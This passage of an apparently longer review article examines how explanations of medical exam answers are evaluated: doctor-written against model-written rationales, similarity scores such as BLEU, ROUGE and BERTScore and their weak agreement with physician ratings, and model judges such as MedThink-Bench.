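| OpenBioLLM's explanation | 65.0% | 66.9% |
| The correct option, with no argument | 39.7% | 35.9% |
| None | 37.8% | 34.5% |
| Explanation of a different question | 31.4% | 33.8% |

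Two clinicians ranked the four explanations for each of 61 questions and also put GPT-4o's first. De la Iglesia and colleagues say the doctors' explanations ranked lower because they were written for final-year students and give only the key points, whereas clinicians reading a case want more context. An explanation that a doctor writes as a good exam aid may therefore not be the one other doctors prefer.

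De la Iglesia and colleagues conclude that the version trained on models' text agrees best with clinicians, but the evidence for that on these questions is weak. The two versions differ only in how they rank Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM, whose scores are less than two points apart in both columns.

The control tests are more informative. An explanation of a different question did not help, so adding medical text is not enough to raise accuracy. The correct option on its own didn't help much either, which is surprising, because the small model could have copied it. De la Iglesia and colleagues designed this test to see whether their evaluator favors arguments over bare answers. But the model was trained only on full explanations, so it may have been unable to use a bare answer.

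This control also does not rule out that an argument reveals the answer. The prompt told the three models not to mention the options, but its worked example begins with "Diffuse axonal injury", and the correct option is "Severe diffuse axonal injury". If the models followed that example, the usefulness of an explanation would depend largely on whether the model that wrote it had picked the right disease. Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri found in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) that GPT-4o by itself answers about 85% of the English questions correctly, which is close to the 83% that the small model scored with GPT-4o's explanations. The usefulness score may therefore be mostly an indirect measure of GPT-4o's accuracy.

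The method did worse on a task about clinical trials, where the clinicians often disagreed with each other. On that task, the version trained on text written by models scored slightly higher with only a label than with any of the explanations. De la Iglesia and colleagues also note that they did not specifically measure factual accuracy.

### Half a million explanations based on Wikipedia

Leaks matter less if a rationale for one question has to help with a different question. Ferrazzi and colleagues tested this on a large scale, with explanations in English, Italian and Spanish. They produced them in four steps:

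- They took questions from MedQA and from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical exam questions, and machine-translated them into Italian and Spanish.
- For each question, they retrieved the five most similar passages from medical Wikipedia articles that exist in all three languages. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, condensed them.
- They gave Qwen3-32B the condensed text, the question, the options and the correct answer, and asked it to reason its way to a conclusion.
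- They discarded any explanation whose final choice did not match the key.

This left more than 530,000 explanations, which Ferrazzi and colleagues call reasoning traces. As in MMedBench, the model was given the answer before it began writing, but here the prompt instructed it to explore the options and not to mention that it had the answer. The traces therefore read as if the model were working out the answer.

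The filter removed less than 5% of the traces, as would be expected when the prompt contains the answer. The low rate is therefore weak evidence for Ferrazzi and colleagues' conclusion that their pipeline usually leads to correct answers. A match with the key was stronger evidence when Gao and colleagues used the same kind of filter on their explanations of MMedBench questions, because their system was not given the key.

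#### Using the traces as examples

Ferrazzi and colleagues first gave models two solved questions similar to the one being asked. Adding reasoning traces to those examples raised the average accuracy of ten open models by 5.8 points. The gain was 7 to 10 points on new questions from the two source exams, but only 1.8 on MedExpQA, which they had kept for testing. Some models did worse with the traces, including Gemma 3 27B, which lost 7 points on MedExpQA in Italian.

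Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the improvement solely to the traces, but the instructions differed too. They told models that received no traces to give only the answer, without reasoning, and told models that received traces to reason step by step. Some of the gain may therefore come from letting the models reason before answering.

When the researchers used randomly chosen examples instead of similar ones, nine models still gained an average of 2.5 points on MedExpQA and 4.7 on MedQA. They interpret this as a benefit of the reasoning in the traces, separate from that of the medical facts. The gain could equally come from the change in instructions. A fairer comparison would ask for step-by-step reasoning in both cases.

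#### Using the traces for training

They also fine-tuned one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different versions of the training text.

| Training text | Average accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 51.6% | |
| Traces written without Wikipedia | 54.3% | 2.7 points |
| Traces written with Wikipedia | 56.7% | 2.4 points |
| The same, with all three languages together | 57.6% | 0.9 points |

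Retrieval alone added 2.4 points. Ferrazzi and colleagues credit Wikipedia with 3.3, but that figure includes the effect of training on three languages together. Retrieval helped most in English, by an average of 5.1 points, compared with 1.7 in Italian and 0.4 in Spanish. Longer English articles may be part of the reason, since matching topics across languages does not ensure equally detailed articles.

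The gain from combining languages also partly reflects the amount of training data, because the combined set was three times as large. The answers-only model is a weak baseline. Without any fine-tuning, the same model scored about 53% when shown two solved questions, so training on answers alone seems to have made it slightly worse. Training on the traces written without Wikipedia improved on that 53% by only a point or so.

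Still, the best version beat the untrained model by about four points, including on MedExpQA. Its questions come from a different exam in a different country, so the answers to training questions cannot have leaked into them. This gain is better evidence that the traces contain something useful than a test on the question a trace explains, but it does not show that their content is true.

### What the doctors found in the explanations

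To see where the errors came from, two doctors first read 20 wrong answers by the best model trained on the traces. They found three kinds of problem: ignoring information in the question, getting medical facts wrong, and reasoning badly from the facts. Eleven doctors, each working in their native language, then checked 75 more explanations for these problems.

The main weakness was medical knowledge, especially the knowledge needed to connect a patient's details with the right condition. In one case, a man has a psoriasis-like rash, inflamed joints, red eyes and sores on his penis after a risky sexual encounter. The model rejected Reiter's syndrome, a form of arthritis that can follow an infection, on the grounds that it doesn't cause such rashes or sores. The reviewer pointed out that they are classic signs of it. The model's logic was reasonable, but this error led it to choose syphilis.

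Another patient has fallen two metres onto his feet and has tingling in his thigh. The model chose to sit him up to examine his neck. The reviewer objected that this could worsen a spinal injury.

The review is too small to show how common such errors are. It covers 75 explanations in three languages, or about 25 per language. Even if the doctors had found no errors in 25 explanations, the true rate could still be about 11%. Only one doctor read each explanation, and Ferrazzi and colleagues describe the errors without giving a rate for each kind.

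It is also unclear how much of the review applies to the half-million traces. The published examples are the trained model's answers to test questions. Ferrazzi and colleagues say in one place that the sample comes from their newly generated traces and in another that the review analyses their best model. They acknowledge that the traces may contain factual errors despite the use of Wikipedia, and they warn against reading them as faithful accounts of how a model decides.

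### Why a useful explanation can be wrong

Judging a rationale by its usefulness can reward false reasoning, as the tendon question shows. A model that reads the version with the swapped tendons will probably choose E, because the rationale still concludes that the boy has cut both. The rationale would then get full marks for usefulness despite its false anatomy. A persuasive argument for an outdated answer, such as the chickenpox vaccination in the Swiss exam, would also score well, because usefulness is measured against the exam's answer key.

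A sound explanation can also score zero if the reader already answers correctly without it. GPT-4o gained an average of only 0.5 points from the examples with traces, far less than most of the smaller models. The best current models have even less room to improve. Researchers can use a weaker model as the reader, as De la Iglesia and colleagues did, but then the score partly reflects gaps in that model's knowledge.

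One remedy is to ask the reader a different question that depends on the same facts. After reading the explanation of the boy's injury, a model could be asked which tendon bends the end joint. The sound version would lead it to the right answer and the swapped version to the wrong one. De la Iglesia and colleagues describe an earlier system, ProxyQA, that similarly judges long texts by whether they contain the information needed to answer further questions. Its drawback is that people have to write good questions for every topic, and in medicine they would need to be doctors.

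### Doctors, models or sources?

The three collections below differ in much more than who wrote them, but they show what each approach tends to offer.

| | Doctors (CasiMedicos) | GPT-4 (MMedBench) | Qwen3-32B with Wikipedia (Ferrazzi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Expert time, given free by volunteers | One model response per question | Retrieval and two model responses per question |
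| Size | 622 questions, each in four languages | 53,566 questions in six languages | More than 530,000 explanations in three languages |
| Options covered | All of them in 27% of cases | Prompt asks only about the correct one | Prompt asks for an analysis of the options |
| Style | Informal, from a few words to several pages' worth of notes | Fairly uniform, about 200 tokens | Fixed three-part format, about 226 words |
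| Check | No systematic second review | People approved 1,136 | Software compared the final choice with the key |
| Main risk | Gaps and unstated steps | Plausible arguments for a wrong key | The same, plus errors in the retrieved text |

Nobody has measured the rate of false medical statements in all three, so the table can't show which is the most accurate. Doctors have one clear advantage in that they can disagree with the answer key or say they are unsure. The volunteer who looked up the kidney disease said they were unsure.

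The models' explanations are the practical choice for training, because volunteers would need a very long time to write half a million. For grading, a few hundred good references are more useful than thousands of unchecked ones. The doctors' explanations would be better references if each one named the decisive findings and addressed every option, and if a second doctor reviewed it.

Showing reviewers the sources could make that review faster. But Ferrazzi and colleagues told Qwen3-32B not to mention the text it had been given, so a doctor who doubts a statement in a trace cannot tell from the trace whether it came from Wikipedia or from the model. Asking for a citation after each medical fact would make the traces read less like independent reasoning, but it would let a reviewer check them.

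## Do text-similarity scores track the quality of a rationale?

MMedBench evaluates a model's rationale mainly by how closely it resembles the one GPT-4 wrote. Qiu and colleagues measured this with the similarity scores BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. These scores require little computation and no doctor, but they are useful only if higher-scoring rationales also tend to be better.

### How the scores work

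BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 count the words that two texts share. Suppose the reference rationale is "Beta blockers should be avoided because the patient has asthma", which has *r* words. A model's rationale has *c* words, and *m* of them match words in the reference. A repeated word can match only as many times as it occurs in the text that uses it less often.

precision = m / c

recall = m / r

BLEU-1 = precision × brevity penalty

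ROUGE-1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BLEU's brevity penalty is 1 if the model's rationale is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the model's rationale. Without the penalty, a model could get a perfect BLEU-1 score by writing only the word "patient", as long as the reference contains that word.

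| Model's rationale | Matching words | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 | Medically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta blockers should be given because the patient has asthma | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Dangerous |
| Asthma makes this drug class dangerous, it can trigger bronchospasm | 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Sound |
| Avoid beta blockers: asthma | 3 of 4 | 0.17 | 0.43 | Sound but terse |

The dangerous rationale scores nine times as high as the one that explains the danger. The terse rationale shows how the two formulas differ. Its precision is 0.75, but because it is much shorter than the reference, the brevity penalty reduces its BLEU-1 score to 0.17.

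Standard BLEU also counts matching runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four precisions. The dangerous sentence scores 0.66, and the bronchospasm sentence scores zero because it shares no two consecutive words with the reference. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. It gives the same 0.90 and 0.10 as ROUGE-1.

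BERTScore tries to give credit for different words with similar meanings. A language model called BERT converts each token into a list of numbers, an embedding, that depends on the words around it. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when BERT treats the tokens as nearly interchangeable. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) gives the usual formulas, which in words are:

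precision = the average similarity between each token in the model's rationale and its closest match in the reference

recall = the average similarity between each token in the reference and its closest match in the model's rationale

BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that BERT gives "given" and "avoided" a similarity of 0.6 and the other nine words of the dangerous sentence a similarity of 1. The sentence then scores (9 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.96. If "asthma" in the bronchospasm sentence has a similarity of 0.9 and the other nine words average 0.6, that sentence scores (0.9 + 9 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.63. With these invented similarities, BERTScore narrows the gap between the two sentences but still scores the dangerous one higher. Opposites such as "given" and "avoided" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be fairly close.

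Qiu and colleagues used a version that gives rare words more weight than common ones, which should help a little. But a real rationale is much longer than ten words. In a 200-word rationale, changing "avoided" to "given" would lower BLEU-1 by only half a point out of 100.

### What the scores show about the models

The table below lists nine of the models that Qiu and colleagues tested. They fully fine-tuned the first seven on MMedBench, including its GPT-4 rationales, and tested the last two zero-shot.

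| Model | Answer accuracy | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMed-Llama 3 | 67.75 | 47.21 | 43.29 | 78.13 |
| MMedLM 2 | 67.30 | 48.81 | 45.29 | 78.87 |
| Llama 3 | 62.79 | 46.76 | 42.84 | 77.85 |
| InternLM 2 | 58.59 | 46.52 | 42.86 | 77.81 |
| MEDITRON | 52.24 | 45.08 | 41.68 | 77.32 |
| InternLM | 45.67 | 42.12 | 39.68 | 75.88 |
| ChatDoctor | 39.53 | 42.21 | 40.01 | 76.22 |
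| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 51.47 | 26.01 | 34.98 | not published |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, zero-shot | 55.20 | 7.28 | 26.03 | not published |

The title of the original table lists the two word-counting scores in the wrong order ("ROUGE-1/BLEU-1"). The first number in each cell is BLEU-1, as the note to the table and the supplement both confirm.

Across the 14 fully fine-tuned models, accuracy varies by 28 points, BLEU-1 by 7 and BERTScore by 3. The narrower ranges aren't necessarily a fault, since the scales measure different things. BLEU-1 puts 80 of the 91 pairs of models in the same order as accuracy does, so models that answer more accurately generally also write text closer to GPT-4's.

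The agreement is weaker among the best models, where it would matter most. MMed-Llama 3 is the most accurate but comes second to MMedLM 2 on all three similarity scores. In English, MMed-Llama 3 answers more questions correctly than the plain Llama 3 it is built on (66.1% against 63.9%), yet its BLEU-1 score is lower (47.6 against 48.7). The lower score doesn't show whether its explanations got slightly worse or moved away from GPT-4's wording for reasons unrelated to quality.

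Qiu and colleagues nevertheless treat small changes in similarity as changes in reasoning. When they extended Llama 3's extra training from English medical text to books and websites in all six languages, BLEU-1 rose by 0.48 points and ROUGE-1 by 0.54, which they describe as "enhancing reasoning capabilities". Half a point means that about one more word in 200 matched GPT-4's text, and they give no margin of error.

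Many of the matching words probably carry little medical content, because two explanations in the same language will share words such as "the", "patient" and "because" whatever their topic. MMedLM 2 has the highest average BLEU-1, at 48.8, but its average was 6.6 when Qiu and colleagues counted only runs of four words. When De la Iglesia and colleagues measured usefulness, they included an explanation of a different question as a control. Using the same control here would show how much of the 48.8 could come from an irrelevant rationale.

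BERTScore is meant to depend less on exact wording than BLEU-1, but its averages add almost no information, putting 89 of the 91 pairs of fully fine-tuned models in the same order. BERTScore values also fall in a narrow range because Qiu and colleagues did not rescale them. Rescaling subtracts the typical similarity of unrelated texts, so that such texts score near zero.

### Medical knowledge or GPT-4's style?

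GPT-3.5 answered about as many questions correctly as MEDITRON, but its BLEU-1 score was 19 points lower. One likely reason is that fine-tuning had taught MEDITRON the typical openings, length and phrasing of GPT-4's explanations.

Length explains part of the gap. Qiu and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's responses are short, which lowers BLEU-1 much more than ROUGE-1 because of the brevity penalty. On ROUGE-1, GPT-3.5 trails MEDITRON by only 7 points. The effect looks even stronger for Gemini, whose BLEU-1 score is barely a quarter of its ROUGE-1 score, much as with the four-word rationale about asthma. Gemini's 7.28 therefore probably reflects very short rationales, which may or may not have been poor explanations.

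MedS-Bench, a later benchmark from the same group, supports this reading. *Towards Evaluating and Building Versatile Large Language Models for Medicine* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark, which covers 11 kinds of clinical task, one of which uses MMedBench's rationales. The researchers gave each model three worked examples before asking for an explanation.

| Model, with three examples | BLEU | ROUGE |
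|---|---|---|
| MMedIns-Llama 3, their own model | 46.90 | 34.54 |
| Claude 3.5 | 46.26 | 36.97 |
| Mistral | 38.14 | 32.28 |
| InternLM 2 | 35.65 | 32.04 |
| Llama 3 | 29.09 | 25.06 |
| MEDITRON | 29.01 | 25.86 |

Claude 3.5 was not fine-tuned on MMedBench, but it scored in the same BLEU range as the models that were. The three examples it was given are too few to teach much medicine, but they are enough to show how long an explanation should be and what it should look like. Comparing Claude with GPT-3.5 doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, because Claude is also a stronger model. Testing GPT-3.5 with and without the examples would isolate their effect.

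Wu and colleagues' model leads by 0.64 points on BLEU, but Claude leads by 2.43 points on ROUGE, so which model is best depends on the metric. Wu and colleagues nonetheless concluded that their own model performed best overall. Their ROUGE scores appear to be ROUGE-L, although the text calls them ROUGE-1, and are not comparable with the ROUGE-1 scores from MMedBench.

Wu and colleagues left GPT-4 out of this comparison because it wrote most of the references, which would have given it an unfair advantage. Qiu and colleagues probably give GPT-4 no rationale score for the same reason.

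Leaving GPT-4 out excludes the model that most obviously benefits from this bias, but any model that has learned to write like GPT-4 still has an advantage over humans and over models that haven't. It would be useful to know how GPT-4 scores when it explains the same questions a second time, and how a physician scores. If GPT-4 got 60 and a good physician got 30, a model's score of 47 would reflect its style more than its medical content.

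### What counts as a word?

BLEU and ROUGE scores depend on how the text is split into words. English puts spaces between words, but Chinese and Japanese don't. A program that relied on spaces would treat a whole Chinese sentence as one word and find almost no matches. Splitting the text into single characters produces more matches, even between different words. For example, 哮喘 (asthma) and 气喘 (wheezing, also used for asthma) share their second character, so half their characters match even though the words are different.

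*MedRECT* (2025), a benchmark on correcting errors in Japanese and English clinical texts, reports how it scores each language. For ROUGE-1, it splits Japanese text into words with the program MeCab and English text at spaces. For BERTScore, it uses one multilingual model for both languages.

Qiu and colleagues don't explain how they split Chinese and Japanese text into units for scoring, but their results suggest that the units were short, perhaps characters or fragments of words. MMedLM 2's ROUGE-L score is 89% to 94% of its ROUGE-1 score in the four European languages, but 71% in Chinese and 67% in Japanese. Many of the matching units in Chinese and Japanese therefore come in a different order, as one would expect if the units were short.

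MMedLM 2 averages 50.0 on BLEU-1 and 44.8 on ROUGE-1 in English, and 37.5 and 28.2 in Russian. A rationale's BLEU-1 score can't be higher than its ROUGE-1 score if both scores use the same words, so the two programs probably split the text differently, perhaps because only one counts punctuation marks.

Exact-match scores have a different problem in Russian, where nouns and adjectives change their endings. Asthma is "астма" as the subject of a sentence, "астмы" in "an attack of asthma" and "астмой" in "ill with asthma". The scores treat these as three unrelated words. This may be one reason MMedLM 2 scores 17 points lower on BLEU-1 in Russian than in Japanese. That gap is more than twice the range between the best and worst fully fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show that the model explains medicine better in Japanese.

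### How well do the scores agree with human raters?

Qiu and colleagues compared their similarity scores with human rankings. They randomly chose 50 test questions in each language and collected rationales from six models. Five postgraduate students from two Chinese medical schools ranked the six rationales for each question, giving the best 6 points and the worst 1. The rationales appeared in no fixed order, so their position didn't reveal which model wrote them. GPT-4 also ranked the same rationales.

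| Model | Raters' average | GPT-4's average | Answer accuracy | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMed-Llama 3 | 4.10 | 4.73 | 67.75 | 47.21 |
| InternLM 2 | 3.88 | 3.84 | 58.59 | 46.52 |
| BioMistral | 3.78 | 3.42 | 57.45 | 45.93 |
| Llama 3 | 3.58 | 3.57 | 62.79 | 46.76 |
| MEDITRON | 3.28 | 2.91 | 52.24 | 45.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.37 | 2.53 | 51.47 | 26.01 |

With 300 questions, a gap of less than about 0.3 between two models' average ratings could easily be due to chance. MMed-Llama 3 leads InternLM 2 by 0.22, so its first place in the raters' ranking is uncertain.

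To measure agreement, Qiu and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same member first and discordant if they don't. Without ties, the formulas are:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

share of pairs in the same order = (1 + τ) / 2

The six models in the table form 15 pairs. BLEU-1 orders 13 of them the same way as the raters, but it ranks Llama 3 above InternLM 2 and BioMistral, while the raters rank it below both. Tau is therefore (13 − 2) / 15, or 0.73. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and −1 means reversed rankings.

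Qiu and colleagues report a Kendall's tau with the raters of 0.538 for BERTScore and 0.660 for GPT-4. If there were no ties, BERTScore put about 77% of pairs in the same order as the raters and GPT-4 about 83%, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

#### What the pairs consist of

The supplement lists each model's average rank in each language, 36 averages in all, and computing tau from them reproduces GPT-4's 0.660. These percentages therefore compare averages over 50 rationales. Averaging hides most of the disagreement about individual rationales, so the percentages don't show how often a score picks the better of two.

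GPT-3.5 also makes the task easier. The raters put it last in every language, and its answers are the shortest, so a score gets many pairs right just by ranking the shortest answers last. Without GPT-3.5, GPT-4's tau falls to 0.57, which means it orders about 79% of pairs correctly.

The 36 averages also include pairs from different languages, such as BioMistral in Russian and Llama 3 in Spanish. The raters' ranks average 3.5 in every language by design, as do GPT-4's, while BERTScores are lower in Russian for every model. If Qiu and colleagues calculated both taus in the same way, BERTScore's tau is lower partly because of differences between languages that the raters had no way to express.

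A fairer test compares models only within a language. The five fine-tuned models form ten pairs per language, or 60 in total. This is how many of them each measure puts in the raters' order, using the published averages:

| Measure | Pairs in the raters' order, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 48 |
| BERTScore | 40 |
| BLEU-1 | 40 |
| Answer accuracy | 38 |
| Expected from guessing | 30 |

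BERTScore tracks the raters' judgments no better than BLEU-1, which counts matching words, and neither clearly does better than the number of questions each model answers correctly. The comparison is rough because the similarity averages cover all approved rationales in a language, not just the 50 that the raters saw, and because it assumes that the raters saw the fully fine-tuned versions of the models. Still, it doesn't support the idea that BERTScore measures something about explanations that BLEU-1 does not.

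#### What the raters were judging

The raters' instructions listed three criteria: whether the model chose the correct answer, whether it reasoned logically instead of repeating the question, and whether it supported its choice with relevant medical knowledge. The ranking therefore mixes explanation quality with answer accuracy. A model that answers more questions correctly will rank higher even if its explanations are no better, and any score that rises with accuracy will appear to match the raters' ranking.

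The raters also saw the correct answer and GPT-4's reference rationale. This would have helped them notice errors, but it may have led them to prefer rationales that resembled the reference. If so, the human ranking also partly measures similarity to the reference. Comparing it with a ranking by raters who had not seen the reference would show how large this effect is.

Qiu and colleagues also don't say, in the paper or its supplement, which of the six languages the five student raters knew or whether they used translations, so the raters may not have been able to read everything they ranked. GPT-4's ranking agrees with the students' on 8 or 9 of the 10 pairs in every language except Russian, where it agrees on 6. The lower agreement in Russian could be due to raters struggling with the language, or to chance, since there were only 50 questions. Qiu and colleagues don't report how often two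 raters agreed with each other either, which would indicate how closely any score could be expected to match the raters' judgments.

Finally, the study left out MMedLM 2, which scored highest on all three similarity measures. If the raters had preferred its rationales to those of the more accurate MMed-Llama 3, that would have been good evidence that similarity scores reflect something about the quality of a rationale that accuracy does not.

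### The case for BERTScore

Qiu and colleagues recommend BERTScore for future models on MMedBench, even though GPT-4 agreed better with their raters. GPT-4 ranked six models against each other, so adding a seventh would mean ranking them all again. BERTScore is calculated separately for each model, so a researcher can score a new model and compare the result with the published ones. Among the scores calculated this way, it also agreed best with the raters.

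The argument doesn't rule out a model judge, because a judge could score each rationale instead of ranking it. And a score that is easy to compare is not much use if the difference between 77.8 and 78.1 has no clear meaning. Another paper, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024), applied eleven scores to models' explanations instead of choosing one. The eleven included ROUGE-L, BERTScore and three scores from a model judge.

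Later evidence partly supports the choice. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* compared automatic scores with physicians' marks for the same answers. Of the four similarity scores, BERTScore correlated best with the physicians' marks, at 0.41, followed by BLEU at 0.36 and ROUGE-L at 0.33. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. But GPT-4's scores reached 0.76 when it also had a reference answer.

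The closest test to MMedBench's task is MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions for which experts wrote out the reasoning. The preprint that introduced it, *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), tested twelve models and found that BERTScore and BLEURT (a score from a model trained to predict human ratings) generally did better than the other similarity scores. But in the published version, the correlations between five similarity scores and the experts' marks ranged from −0.17 to 0.45, depending on the score and the model. Even at 0.45, a score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the marks.

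These references came from experts, so the use of GPT-4's text can't fully explain the weak results. The references contained useful information, since a model judge given them reached correlations of 0.68 to 0.87, compared with 0.01 to 0.27 for one without them. The similarity scores, which were computed from the same references, captured much less of that information.

### When the same idea scores below zero

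*FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) warns against judging rationales by their similarity to a reference. The study used 345 plain-language summaries of clinical trials, written by three language models. Two fifth-year medical students rated whether each summary described the patients, treatments and results accurately, and wrote a short rationale for each rating. Language models then did the same task, and the study compared the models' rationales with the students' using BERTScore.

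In one case, a student noted in a few words that the summary mentioned the comparison treatment, a placebo. Llama 2 made the same point in a much longer rationale. The two rationales had a rescaled BERTScore of −0.182, which is lower than the typical score of zero for unrelated texts.

Empty rationales also received high similarity scores. A small model called Alpaca tended to write slight variations on the rating scale's wording, such as "The interventions were described accurately". The students often used the same wording, so Alpaca's phrases matched theirs. On the treatments, Alpaca had the highest average BERTScore of all the systems, although it wrote a rationale in only 11% of cases and its ratings barely correlated with the students'.

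These rationales justify a rating rather than an exam answer, and the students' were often very short. But MMedBench has the same two weaknesses. A model may express a sound idea at a different length from GPT-4, and GPT-4's rationales contain stock phrases that a fine-tuned model can learn to copy.

Joseph and colleagues also found that existing automatic measures of factual accuracy agreed with the students on which models were more accurate overall, but correlated poorly with their ratings of individual summaries. A similar gap on MMedBench would explain how BERTScore can have a fairly high tau on averages and still be a poor guide to whether a particular rationale is safe.

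### Do the scores ever work?

Similarity scores track quality better when good texts are supposed to look alike. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) used them on reports about three-dimensional dental scans. These reports have a fairly standard structure and vocabulary, and those with higher BLEU and ROUGE-L scores had fewer errors and were ranked higher by specialists. The scores' correlation with the number of omissions was −0.45 to −0.48, and with the number of incorrect statements −0.32 to −0.36. The researchers consider the scores useful for quick comparisons, but not a substitute for expert review of safety and correctness.

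The scores are probably better at detecting omissions because a missing finding removes several matching words, while a false one may change only a single word, as "given" did in the asthma example. *ReEvalMed* (2025), which tested ways of scoring medical reports, also found that BLEU was relatively good at detecting omissions. However, BLEU and ROUGE-L scores often fell when changes in style or structure made no clinical difference.

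Exam rationales can vary much more than scan reports. One doctor may argue from the patient's symptoms and another by ruling out the other options, and both may be right. In *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, a study of computer-generated diagnoses, ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.11 with human ratings of diagnostic accuracy.

A high similarity score may come from matching parts of the reference that the source material doesn't support. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) compared models' summaries of hospital stays with reference summaries by physicians. Most facts in the references had no identifiable support in the records that the models received. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with how well the model reproduced these unsupported facts, but at only 0.10 with how well it reproduced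 the supported ones. The corresponding correlations for BLEU-4 were 0.43 and 0.04.

Nobody systematically checked the medical facts in the references GPT-4 wrote for MMedBench. If a reference includes a false statement, a model that repeats it matches more of the reference's words than a model that corrects it.

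## Can a model judge stand in for a physician?

A model judge is a language model that researchers prompt to grade or rank another model's text. It costs far less than a physician and, unlike similarity scores, can usually tell a statement from its opposite. On narrow tasks, such as checking whether a rationale contains a particular statement, a model judge can come close to a physician's judgment. On broader questions, such as whether advice is safe, model judges often disagree with physicians and with each other.

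### What each kind of judge receives

There are four main designs, and each leaves room for different errors.

| Design | What the judge receives | What it returns | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The question and two or more rationales | An order | A false statement that all the rationales share |
| Grading on a scale | The question, one rationale and a list of criteria | A score for each criterion | A false statement that the judge model also "believes" |
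| Comparison with a reference answer | The model's answer and the correct one | Match or no match, or a degree of closeness | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Step check | The question, one rationale and one step from an expert's list | Yes or no | A false statement about anything not on the list |

The rationale that swaps the two flexor tendons but correctly chooses E may still come first in a judge's ranking if the others are worse. A judge that scores on a scale will deduct marks for the swap only if it has the anatomy right. A judge that compares final answers will pass the rationale. Checking its steps against the expert's list should catch the error if the list specifies which tendon bends which joint.

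GPT-4 worked as a ranking judge on MMedBench, but grading on a scale needs criteria. Some of these come from medical schools. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) traces them to IDEA, a tool for marking the notes that medical students write when they admit a patient. IDEA covers the case summary, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation and the alternatives. Agreement between its raters was moderate, at 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A revised version, R-IDEA, reached 0.84.

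Both versions measure how well someone writes down their reasoning, which is a reasonable proxy for a student's thinking, but language models write fluently whether or not the medicine is right. For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, physicians instead wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave some criteria negative points, so a harmful statement can lower the score even when everything else is correct.

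### MedThink-Bench: one step at a time

MedThink-Bench uses the step check. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* built it from ten public datasets, removing duplicates and questions with images. Medical experts then picked 500 questions that need several steps of reasoning, across ten domains from anatomy and pharmacology to prognosis and ethics. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning for each question as a list of steps, and a third resolved any disagreements.

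The judge, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, receives the question, a model's rationale and one expert step, and decides whether the rationale supports that step. It repeats this for every step on the list.

score for one question = expert steps found in the rationale / all expert steps

The benchmark score is the average over all questions. For comparison, the researchers tried a judge without a reference. It had to estimate how many steps the question needed and then count how many the rationale covered.

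| Method | Scores of the twelve models | Correlation with experts' scores | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.45 to 0.76 | | 3,708 minutes |
| Judge with the expert steps | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 | 311 minutes |
| Judge without a reference | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.27 | not published |
| Five similarity scores | 0.55 to 0.63 (BERTScore) | −0.17 to 0.45 | 9 minutes for all five |

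The judge without a reference was far too generous. Its score for the weakest model was higher than the experts' score for the strongest.

The judge's high correlation with the experts shows less than it seems to. The paper gives two accounts of the experts' task. In one passage, each expert decided which steps were necessary. In the description of the procedure, the experts looked for the steps already on the list, just as the judge did. If the second account is right, the correlation shows that GPT-4o-mini finds listed steps much as a physician does, but not that it would agree with a physician who read the rationale freely and marked anything wrong. The judge without a reference was also at a disadvantage, because it made up its own list while the experts used the official one.

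The choice of judge mattered little among larger models. Seven of them gave the same set of rationales average scores between 0.52 and 0.55. Three small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, gave 0.70 to 0.89, so they evidently gave too many positive judgments. Across five differently worded prompts, the score ranged only from 0.54 to 0.57.

The times in the table appear to be for one model's 500 rationales. That would be about seven minutes per rationale for an expert and 37 seconds for the judge, a 70-billion-parameter medical model in this test. The study gives no prices, but in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), a clinician cost $9.17 per response and the most expensive judge about 12 cents in English. Neither comparison includes writing the reference, which took at least two physicians per question for MedThink-Bench. But the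 physicians only had to write it once, and it can be used to mark any number of models.

### A worked example with four steps

Suppose that an expert wrote this list for the question about the boy with the cut finger:

1. The superficial flexor tendon bends the middle joint.
2. The deep flexor tendon bends the end joint.
3. The boy can bend neither joint, so he has cut both tendons.
4. The small muscles of the hand help to bend the knuckle, which he can still do, so the injury has spared them.

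Four invented rationales, all of which choose E, would score as follows.

| Rationale | Steps found | Score | Medically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all four steps | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | Sound |
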